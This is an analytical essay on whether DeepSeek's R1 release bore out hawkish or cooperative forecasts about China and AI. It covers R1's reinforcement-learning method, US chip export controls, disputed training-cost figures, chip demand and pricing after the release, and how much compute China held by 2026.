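# The DeepSeek R1 release as a test of hawkish and cooperative predictions about China and AI

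## What DeepSeek released and what each side had expected

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in May 2023. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that solved hard problems in mathematics and programming about as well as o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek also put R1's weights online. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A model released this way is called open-weight.

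When R1 came out, the United States had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China for more than two years, in part to slow the development of models like this one. In the policy debate, some people took R1 as proof that the restrictions had failed, and others took it as a reason to tighten them. Still others thought it made a race look like a worse idea than before. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, held all of these positions. Quite a few of them had made forecasts about China before R1 existed, and those forecasts can now be checked against nearly two years of events.

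### The model

R1 is a reasoning model. Unlike an ordinary chat model, which starts on its answer at once, it first writes out long working in which it can try, check and abandon approaches. OpenAI showed o1, the model that made the technique famous, in September 2024 and kept the details of its method private. Many observers assumed that the method was years ahead of anything abroad, according to Ball (2025) in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, but R1 appeared four months after o1. (Dean Ball was then a policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and writes from outside safety circles.)

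DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them to process any given token, the word fragment that a language model reads and writes. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, using chip time that the company valued at about $5.6 million in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

The step from V3 to R1 was reinforcement learning, which means letting a model try things and strengthening whatever scores well. DeepSeek described the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took the base version of V3, the model as it stood before anyone had taught it to hold a conversation, and gave it questions whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding problems. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. The program awarded points for a correct final answer and for putting the working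 in the required place. Nobody graded the working itself. A formula then compared each attempt with the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here r is an attempt's score and A is its "advantage". Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful attempt gets roughly +1.7 and each failure roughly −0.6. A question the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, contributes nothing, because every score equals the mean. An older method needed a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should do. Using the group's average made that second model unnecessary.

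This produced a first model, R1-Zero. During training, its success rate on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it rechecked its own steps more often, though DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. The reasoning was also hard to read and switched between English and Chinese partway through.

To fix that, DeepSeek started again from the V3 base with a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning, adding a reward for staying in one language. It then used the resulting model to generate worked solutions, kept the correct ones, and trained on about 800,000 samples, a quarter of them on ordinary tasks such as writing and translation. A last round of reinforcement learning, which added rewards for helpful and harmless answers, produced R1.

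| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics, % correct | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics, % correct | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, rating | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, % correct | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code, % correct | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts, % correct | 30.1 | 47.0 |

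R1 tied with o1 at mathematics and contest programming, was somewhat behind at science and code editing, and was well behind at recalling facts. The comparison is a little rough because DeepSeek found it difficult to get access to o1 from mainland China and copied OpenAI's published scores instead of running the tests itself. By then OpenAI had also announced a stronger successor, o3, but had not yet released it.

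DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and a paper on its method, but it did not release the training data. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

### The chip rules in January 2025

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, restricted exports of the best of them to China. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022) records a briefing at which officials said the aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase that the national security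 adviser, Jake Sullivan, had used that September.

The rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, as the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* explained. Nvidia had two such chips, the A100 and the newer H100. By March 2023 it had made a version of the H100 for Chinese customers, the H800, which avoided the rule by slowing the chip's connections while leaving its calculating power largely intact. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the connection speed fell from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, but a Chinese industry source cited, via Reuters, in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gimps H100 Hopper GPU to sell as H800 to China* put the reduction at about half.

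Slow connections matter because no single chip can hold a model of V3's size, so the chips must divide the work and constantly pass results to one another. A chip sits idle while it waits for data. To reduce this waiting, DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that let the chips calculate and communicate at the same time, and reported that the two overlapped almost completely.

In October 2023 the Bureau closed the loophole. The new rule was based on a chip's total processing performance and how densely it packed that performance, so a fast chip was no longer exempt because its connections were slow. This brought the H800 under control. Nvidia responded with the H20, also derived from the H100. It has fewer computing cores but fast memory, so it is better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one. The H20 was still legal to sell to China when R1 came out.

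On 15 January 2025, five days before R1's release, the departing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips without a licence. Most other countries faced limits on the total computing power they could import. Applications from China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of refusal. The rule was also meant to restrict Chinese companies' access to computing power through third countries, including by renting it from cloud providers. It took effect on publication, but companies had 120 days to comply with most of it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It had therefore constrained almost nobody by the time R1 was released, and it could not have affected a model that was already finished.

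DeepSeek said it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. In a later, expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, it reported using 512 H800s for the reinforcement learning, for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, after trial runs with a smaller model on A100s. If that account is complete, R1 was trained mainly on chips that American law had allowed Nvidia to sell to China for part of 2023. Ball thought the H800 was so similar to the H100 that DeepSeek was in effect using the same equipment as OpenAI.

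### Hawks and cooperation advocates

Two broad camps had been arguing about China well before the release. The hawks want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, chiefly by denying it chips. Their reasoning starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration's chip policy was based partly on the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. If that is right, even a modest lead matters a great deal, and chips are the one ingredient that the United States and its allies can withhold. Much of this camp is outside the AI safety community. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, a US government panel led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, voiced an early version of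 the camp's worries, warning that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans."

Cooperation advocates want the two countries to agree on limits, safety work or joint development instead of racing. They worry about a different danger, that a system far more capable than people might escape its builder's control, which would be a disaster for both countries whichever of them had won. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China and the United States each have a vital interest in averting the race. It also warns that a China which is not racing today may feel compelled to start if enough people insist that a race is on.

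Hawks and cooperation advocates disagree largely about what China would do if the United States slowed down. Hawks expect China to carry on and take the lead. Cooperation advocates think it might slow down too, or that it was never racing. Both positions therefore depend on beliefs about what China can do and what it wants. The hawkish position also requires China to be strong enough to be dangerous but dependent enough on American chips for an export ban to hurt.

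Many people hold parts of both views. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) mentions analysts who concluded from R1 that Washington should use export controls to hold China back rather than speed up its own AI programme. These analysts are hawkish about chips but oppose racing. The paper also recommends that a centralised project spend heavily on intelligence about Chinese progress, because leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race may take reckless risks.

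### What safety circles had predicted

Some forecasts from safety circles had treated China as barely a competitor. The best known come from LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place. After R1, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum, collected several of these forecasts and accused the community of having been "confidently wrong in a specific direction". It suggested that many people had believed China was weak because calls for a pause in Western AI development are easier to make if nobody else is close behind.

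The bluntest entry in the collection is from Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. It quotes him from a podcast as seeing "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Leahy replied that the recording was two years old, that only American companies had been stoking a race at the time, and that others had since joined it, as he had warned they might. His remark is defensible as a description of 2023 but was a poor guide to what would happen next, and he said he had since updated his views.

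A second entry in the collection omits a qualifier. It quotes a writer called Eva_B as claiming that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with the United States to develop AGI. In the original post, *The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist*, the sentence continues "primarily via scaling Large Language Models". The full claim is narrower, because it is about one route to AGI, the one American companies were taking. V3 still counts against it, since V3 is a very large language model and someone in China evidently had the resources to build it.

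Other forecasts were about motives. On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before R1, Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) quoted Max Tegmark, a physicist and prominent cooperation advocate, who argued that China's leaders would have reason not to build AGI even without an American rival, because "they want to be in control". The journalist Garrison Lovely had been more careful that November. A congressional commission had just recommended that the United States race to build AGI, and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was already racing. Lovely went through the commission's 793-page report and found no evidence for this. He said he was not claiming that China wasn't racing, but asked why, if solid evidence existed, the report had left it out.

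The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who has a large following in these circles, made a forecast that has held up better than its critics allow. *Why were we wrong about China and AI?* reproduces a comment in which he described a Chinese research culture that avoided daring leaps but was capable of "extremely high quality world-class followup" once it had a clear target. R1 fits that description well, since it matched a target that OpenAI had set four months earlier. Lovely defended Gwern on much the same grounds, arguing that V3 and R1 were impressive but did not push the limits of what AI could do. Lovely conceded that another part of the comment had held up less well.

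In *China-AI forecasts*, a LessWrong post of 26 February 2024, Nathan Barnard doubted that China would be a serious challenger without political reforms, which he thought very unlikely while Xi Jinping was alive. The collection lists the post among its bad predictions. By contrast, *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a speaker who had found "quiet confidence" among Chinese scientists and investors that chip controls would not make the country fall far behind.

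The sceptics also had some reason to discount alarm about China, because Western observers had tended to overestimate Chinese AI in earlier years, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out. The quotations do not really support the charge that the sceptics all made the same mistake, since some concern China's abilities and others its government's intentions. R1 is strong evidence about ability, but because it came from a private company backed by a hedge fund, it reveals very little about what the Communist Party wants.

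### The week of the release

For several days after 20 January, mostly specialists followed the news. Then the public began downloading DeepSeek's app, and by 26 January it topped Apple's list of most downloaded apps, just ahead of ChatGPT. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, and the S&P 500, a broad index of American stocks, fell 1.5%.

The losses were concentrated among companies that sell chips, which suggests that investors had not concluded that China had won. Meta, which develops its own AI models, rose 1.9%, Amazon barely moved and Microsoft fell 2.1%. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, traces the chip companies' losses to DeepSeek's reported costs, because if a model this good was so cheap to train and run, the world might need fewer chips than analysts had assumed. He also cautions that the fall came during an earnings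 season and that his figures do not isolate R1's share of it.

Commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into a space race. Later analysis made the comparison seem somewhat overstated, since a simple extrapolation of existing trends would have predicted a model about as good as R1. By 28 January, Ball had listed the questions that commentators and policymakers were asking, including whether export controls had failed and whether America's lead had disappeared, and had answered no to both.

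### What would count as being wrong

On LessWrong, the person who wrote *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* pressed Lovely to say what evidence would change his mind about whether China was racing. Lovely suggested some dramatic step, such as a government gathering a large share of the country's compute (its AI chips and the time available on them) into projects that it owned or had under contract. He cited *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which almost half of China's AI compute ends up working for a single collective, as an example. His critic rejected the test, replying that China had caught up whether or not anyone called it racing. The argument went badly because Lovely was using "racing" to talk about the state's share of the chips, while his critic was talking about the gap between the two countries' models.

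A forecast can be proved wrong only if it specifies a quantity and a date. "No appreciable risk" specifies neither, so its author and his critics can disagree about it indefinitely. Tegmark's remark could be restated to include both, for example as a prediction that by the end of 2026 Beijing will have put a binding limit on the most capable models that Chinese companies may train.

A forecast also needs to specify a mechanism. Suppose a hawk predicts that Chinese models will still be a year behind American ones at the end of 2026, and they are. If Chinese companies had all the chips they wanted but lagged because they lacked money or experienced researchers, the forecast came true even though export controls didn't cause the lag. The hawk has to say in advance that a chip shortage will cause the lag, and that the shortage will show up in smaller training runs, delayed releases, and companies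 turning customers away.

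## The claim that export controls had backfired

On 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell 17%, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank outside AI safety circles, published a commentary on what DeepSeek's models meant for chip export controls. It concluded that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress in AI instead of slowing it.

### The scarcity argument

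Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) starts from an assumption common among American AI companies and officials, that a highly capable model requires an enormous amount of compute. Companies that believe this treat spending on chips as at least as important as hiring good engineers. It argues that people with plentiful compute feel less pressure to use it well. Engineers in China could not get the best chips in such large numbers, so they looked for ways to train good models with fewer. That search produced V3 and R1, and other Chinese companies under the same rules were surely searching too.

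The commentary listed two older weaknesses of the controls, a black market in chips and the renting of chips abroad, and called the effect of scarcity on innovation "arguably more fundamental". It predicted that China would inevitably learn to make leading-edge chips and would then have both the chips and the efficient methods. It therefore argued that the United States would do better to invest at home and regulate lightly than to try to hinder its rivals. The commentary acknowledged that all of this depended on DeepSeek's reported training costs being accurate.

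Carter Price and Brien Alkire of the research organisation RAND also said in *What DeepSeek Means for AI Competition* (2025) that limits on chips had pushed DeepSeek to concentrate on optimisation. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, repeated the point in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). In congressional testimony in April 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings said Chinese companies were resorting to clever engineering to make up for a lack of compute. He attributed the lack to export controls, the weakness and short supply of Chinese chips, and Chinese companies having much less money than American ones.

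Chan's version is much weaker than the original. Engineers who work around a shortage may still be worse off than if they had never had one. What a company can train depends roughly on the number of chips it has multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. If export controls cut a company's chips to a quarter of what it would have bought, and the shortage makes its engineers twice as efficient, the company ends up with half the effective compute it would have had. For the controls to have backfired, the shortage would have to make the engineers more than four times as efficient, using methods they would not have found anyway. American companies would also have to be slow to copy those methods, which is unlikely because DeepSeek published them.

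Nobody can observe a China without export controls, but the claim that they backfired has consequences that anyone can check. If huge amounts of compute matter less than people thought, demand for chips should have weakened as DeepSeek's methods spread. If a shortage of chips leads companies to find savings they would otherwise miss, Chinese models should have stayed much cheaper than American ones of the same ability, and the companies with the most chips should have been poor at finding savings.

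### What the $5.6 million paid for

The figure that made R1 famous comes from a short multiplication. Gregory Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, went through it. (Allen directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, and is also outside safety circles.) DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of H800 time to train V3, and priced each hour at $2:

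$$2{,}788{,}000 \text{ hours} \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000$$

Spread over DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, that is about 57 days of continuous running, which is entirely plausible.

The sum covers only the final, successful run. As Allen pointed out, it leaves out the hundreds of experiments that taught DeepSeek's engineers how to set up that run, and DeepSeek itself had excluded earlier research from the figure. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying a cluster, because it prices chips as if the company had rented them by the hour. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consulting firm that Allen cites, estimated from anonymous sources that DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on chip servers alone, about 290 times the figure for the final run.

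V3's figure also excludes the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Taboga notes that a later, peer-reviewed account put the compute cost of that stage at about $294,000. This is consistent with DeepSeek's report that it ran 512 H800s for 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, which comes to about 142,000 chip hours, or $285,000 at the same $2 rate. The published figures for V3 and the reinforcement learning total less than $6 million.

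American companies also leave out these large expenses when they talk about single training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs behind released models. Setting DeepSeek's $5.6 million against an American company's whole budget therefore compares one run with thousands. A fairer comparison is with estimates of the compute cost of single American models. Taboga quotes $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. V3 still looks very cheap next to those, although GPT-4 came out almost two years before R1, which is a long time in this industry.

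### Amodei's arithmetic

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude and competes with DeepSeek. He comes from AI safety circles and is hawkish on chip exports. In the week after R1's release, he argued that V3's cost was roughly what anyone following the industry should have expected.

The argument in Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, rests on the fact that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls all the time, as researchers improve both the models and the software that runs them. Amodei guessed that it was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. But V3 was not as good as Sonnet. Amodei put the difference at a factor of two, meaning that V3 performed like a model trained with half the effective compute.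 Multiplying the two gives the saving that he considered normal:

$$4 \ (\text{a year of falling costs}) \times 2 \ (\text{weaker model}) = 8$$

Amodei would not give Sonnet's exact cost, saying only that it was "a few $10M's". Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with that range.

This calculation rests mostly on guesses and unverified figures. Amodei called the fourfold annual rate a guess. He introduced the factor of two with "let's say" and thought it generous to DeepSeek. Readers have to trust his figure for Sonnet's cost, and he relied on DeepSeek's figure for V3. The conclusion is also sensitive to the fourfold rate. In 2020 Amodei's own team had published a rate of 1.68 a year, which left out improvements in hardware and in how efficiently software used it. At that rate, the normal saving would be about 3.4-fold instead of eightfold. If Sonnet cost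 $45 million, V3 should then have cost about $13 million, and DeepSeek beat the trend by more than a factor of two. Amodei had reason to think that progress had sped up since 2020, but his claim that V3 was "on-trend at best" depends on his guess about how much.

He treated R1 separately. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that nobody had yet spent much on it, and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for a huge gain. For a short time, then, any company with a strong general model could produce a reasoning model cheaply. The $294,000 figure, which became public later, fits this account.

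Amodei also disputed the claim that scarcity had driven DeepSeek to innovate. He wrote that its engineers were "simply very talented" and that the export controls were not the main reason for their innovations. He cited a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the big American companies had, though he acknowledged that the report might be wrong. Even if it was right, the number of chips does not settle whether scarcity drove the innovations, because a company with a half or a third of its rivals' chips is also under some pressure to economise.

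V3's design is better evidence, but it is mixed. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's techniques are ideal for chips with slow connections, like the H800s that Nvidia made to comply with the controls. The controls almost certainly shaped this engineering, but much of it recovered performance that they had taken away, which is less useful to a company with ordinary H100s. Amodei singled out different improvements, including a better way of managing the memory that stores a model's computations on the text so far, and an extreme version of "mixture of experts", the design that lets V3 use only a fraction of its weights on each token. Both save money on any chip, so a company with unlimited H100s would have wanted them too.

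DeepSeek also benefited from coming second. Epoch AI argues that if most of the expense of a new model is in finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leader can reproduce the result at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that long reasoning improved results. DeepSeek would have had the advantage of coming second with or without export controls.

### Chip demand after R1

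Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" and expected spending on training to keep rising. In his example, a $10 million model can do 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model can do 60%. A discovery that halves costs lets a company reach 40% for $5 million or 60% for $50 million. He argued that because a more capable model is worth so much more, companies keep spending and use the savings to train more capable models. He expected both American and Chinese companies to apply DeepSeek's methods to training runs costing billions.

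Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, according to Taboga. Use of AI grew much faster. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Traffic to the closed models of the four leading American companies grew almost fortyfold, even though their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. Taboga sees this as a case of the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

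Individual companies' budgets show the same pattern. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

This spending is strong evidence against the idea that huge amounts of compute had stopped mattering. It isn't conclusive, because it reflects what companies believe about compute, and they could all be wrong. But these companies had read DeepSeek's papers and had a clear financial reason to buy fewer chips if they could.

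### Prices for the same ability

At its release, R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much per output token as OpenAI's o1-preview. If scarcity had given Chinese engineers a lasting advantage, a large part of that price gap should have lasted too.

The next Chinese model to shake the stock market was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Taboga compares it with its contemporaries using figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which runs every model through the same tests and records the total cost. This is more informative than the price per token because some models use far more tokens than others to reach an answer. Kimi K3 used about 130 million in the tests, twice the median.

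| Model | Developer's country | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and cost 35% less to run, a much smaller discount than R1's. Grok 4.5, an American model that performed slightly worse, was cheaper than either of the Chinese models.

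The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) made a more careful comparison with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a model it placed about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI excluded American models that were clearly less able or clearly more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. It then compared the cost of running each model on problems that both had solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. So by spring 2026 an American company that had always had access to the best chips was selling similar ability at a similar price.

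Other estimates show a much wider gap. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* reports that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as their American rivals. The bank UBS put Chinese prices at 10 to 20% of foreign ones and estimated that the companies still kept gross margins of 20 to 40% (TechNode, 2026). If so, they are not simply selling at a loss. But these figures cover the whole market, in which most of the well-known American products are larger and more capable than the Chinese ones. I give CAISI's result more weight because CAISI held ability roughly constant, and the scarcity argument is about the cost of the same ability.

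Training costs are harder to dismiss. UBS thought that leading Chinese models might cost a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign systems. The Takshashila Institution quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, as saying that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American companies do and run six to nine months behind. Over six to nine months, Amodei's fourfold trend makes a given level of ability two to three times cheaper, which leaves a further factor of roughly four to explain. Better engineering under scarcity could explain it, but so could the advantage of coming second, training on American models' outputs, or different ways of counting costs. Nobody has published the accounts needed to tell these explanations apart.

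### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic released information that bears on the whole dispute, though China was not the subject. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist about how companies might limit the pace of AI development. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs). He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed that Anthropic used more operations.

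This supports the Brookings argument in one respect. The size of a training run is a weaker guide to a model's ability than most people in the debate had supposed, and better methods accounted for much of the model's ability. A standard rule of thumb, six operations per active weight per token, puts V3's training run at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of Anthropic's threshold.

The pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that many plans for an international agreement on AI depend on monitoring large stocks of chips, and would fail if small, unmonitored stocks were enough to build something dangerous. Export controls have a similar weakness, because the number of chips China needs for any given ability keeps shrinking. Another user replied that Anthropic had referred only to "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

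The disclosure fits much less well with the idea that scarcity produces efficient methods. Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, and no export control applied to it. Yet it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to remarks by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This is the company's opinion of itself, but the low compute totals support it. Rich companies also have good reason to economise, since halving the cost of a $500 million run saves $250 million, compared with $2.5 million for a $5 million run.

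Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers need chips to discover better methods, as well as to train the final model. Another LessWrong writer, Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli uses a formula from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

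$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Under the formula, a company with the same staff and a quarter of the chips would see its progress fall by nearly half, and would need about three times as much research labour to make up the loss. The formula is a rough model of American laboratories and doesn't include the effect that the scarcity argument relies on, which is that shortages make people more inventive. For that effect to offset the loss, the chip shortage would have to make each researcher about three times as productive.

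### Verdict

The claim that export controls sped China up is probably false. The controls pushed DeepSeek's engineers to find some real savings, especially in getting around the H800's slow connections. But chip demand rose, American companies matched much of the price advantage, and one of the best-supplied laboratories in the world found large efficiencies without facing a shortage. Commentators had better grounds for saying that the industry put too much weight on the size of individual training runs.

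## The claim that the controls had not yet had time to work

Some defenders of export controls thought R1 had come out too early to show whether the controls worked. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang made this case in late January 2025 in an essay for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Heim comes from AI safety circles and studies how governments can use computing hardware to govern AI, and Huang has written on Beijing's plans for AI governance. They thought the controls took effect with a delay and that most of the damage to Chinese AI was still to come.

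### Why the effect would come late

Heim and Huang dated the first real restrictions to October 2023, when the United States stopped sales of the H800. In the year before that, Chinese customers bought roughly 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s (a version of the A100 that Nvidia had slowed in the same way), according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026). Chips last for years, so a Chinese company could still train a strong model at the end of 2024 on hardware it had bought legally. Heim and Huang expected trouble to start when Chinese companies had to upgrade or expand. Those companies were running data centres with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building ones for hundreds of thousands.

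They did not expect the controls to stop any particular model. V3 needed only 2,048 chips, and a capable company can usually get that many. The controls would do more harm to a company's other uses of chips. AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their compute for deployment, or running finished models for users. A company short of chips has to turn users away or charge them more, so it earns less to invest in the next model.

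Deployment chips also help with research. Companies train new models partly on the output of finished ones, as DeepSeek did for R1. A company with fewer chips produces less of this synthetic data and can run fewer experiments. Heim and Huang suspected that DeepSeek had needed many chips to learn how to use fewer, since it had run Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s. Ball similarly argued that the controls were meant to deny China an "AI computing ecosystem" and were never likely to stop a single company from reaching a particular benchmark score.

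Heim and Huang themselves pointed out a weakness in this argument. Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which was very good for deployment. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. For the first 18 months, then, the controls did least to restrict deployment, where Heim and Huang expected the largest effect.

### Liang's factor of four

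DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already complained about the controls. In July 2024 he told a Chinese interviewer that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, also contains an estimate that people on the hawkish side quoted often after R1. Liang thought that the best Chinese companies were behind by a factor of two in model structure and training methods, and by another factor of two in how much their models learned from the same data:

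$$2 \times 2 = 4$$

A Chinese company would therefore need four times as much computing power to get the same result. Heim and Huang described this as a "compute disadvantage" that the export controls had widened. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Allen attributed it to the use of H800s instead of H100s.

In the interview, Liang was describing a gap in know-how, which fits neither reading. Chinese companies needed more chips because they got less out of each one. This handicap is separate from the embargo and multiplies its effect, so a company with a quarter of its rival's chips and a quarter of its efficiency has a sixteenth of the effective compute. Liang said that DeepSeek was trying to close the efficiency gap, and V3 suggests that it had closed much of it within half a year. His remark about the embargo supports the time-lag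 argument, but the fourfold efficiency gap he described mostly doesn't, because no export rule stopped Chinese engineers from designing better models.

### A date for the forecast

Heim and Huang did not say when the effect would appear, but Ball linked it to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, which had only just begun to reach data centres. He wrote that the gap between American and Chinese models "could widen yet again" as the chips spread, and he expected later reasoning models to need far more compute to run. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, another Washington think tank outside safety circles, noted that most Blackwell orders had slipped to late 2025. Companies need some months to install chips and train models on them, so the effect should have been visible during 2026.

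A fair version of the forecast is that three things would be true by the end of 2026. American companies would have several times as much compute as Chinese ones, and the multiple would be growing. Chinese companies would be delaying models or limiting services for lack of chips. The lag in capability between Chinese and American models would be longer than it was when R1 came out.

Some who stressed compute did not expect the last part. The AI Futures Project, the safety group behind *AI 2027*, wrote in *Why America Wins* that in its scenario China stays three to six months behind through 2028. It forecast a steady lag that China could not close because it was short of compute.

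### How much compute China has

In April 2026 ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies could use. It converted each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by that of an H100.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
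| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models would need, came to almost the same total. The figures for renting and smuggling are still very uncertain.

The chips that China imported before October 2023 add up to only about 217,000 H100-equivalents, less than 8% of the total. By spring 2026, then, this old stock was too small to explain a weak effect of the controls. Chinese companies had reached the point that Heim and Huang were waiting for, and had got past it by renting chips abroad, buying Chinese ones and smuggling others.

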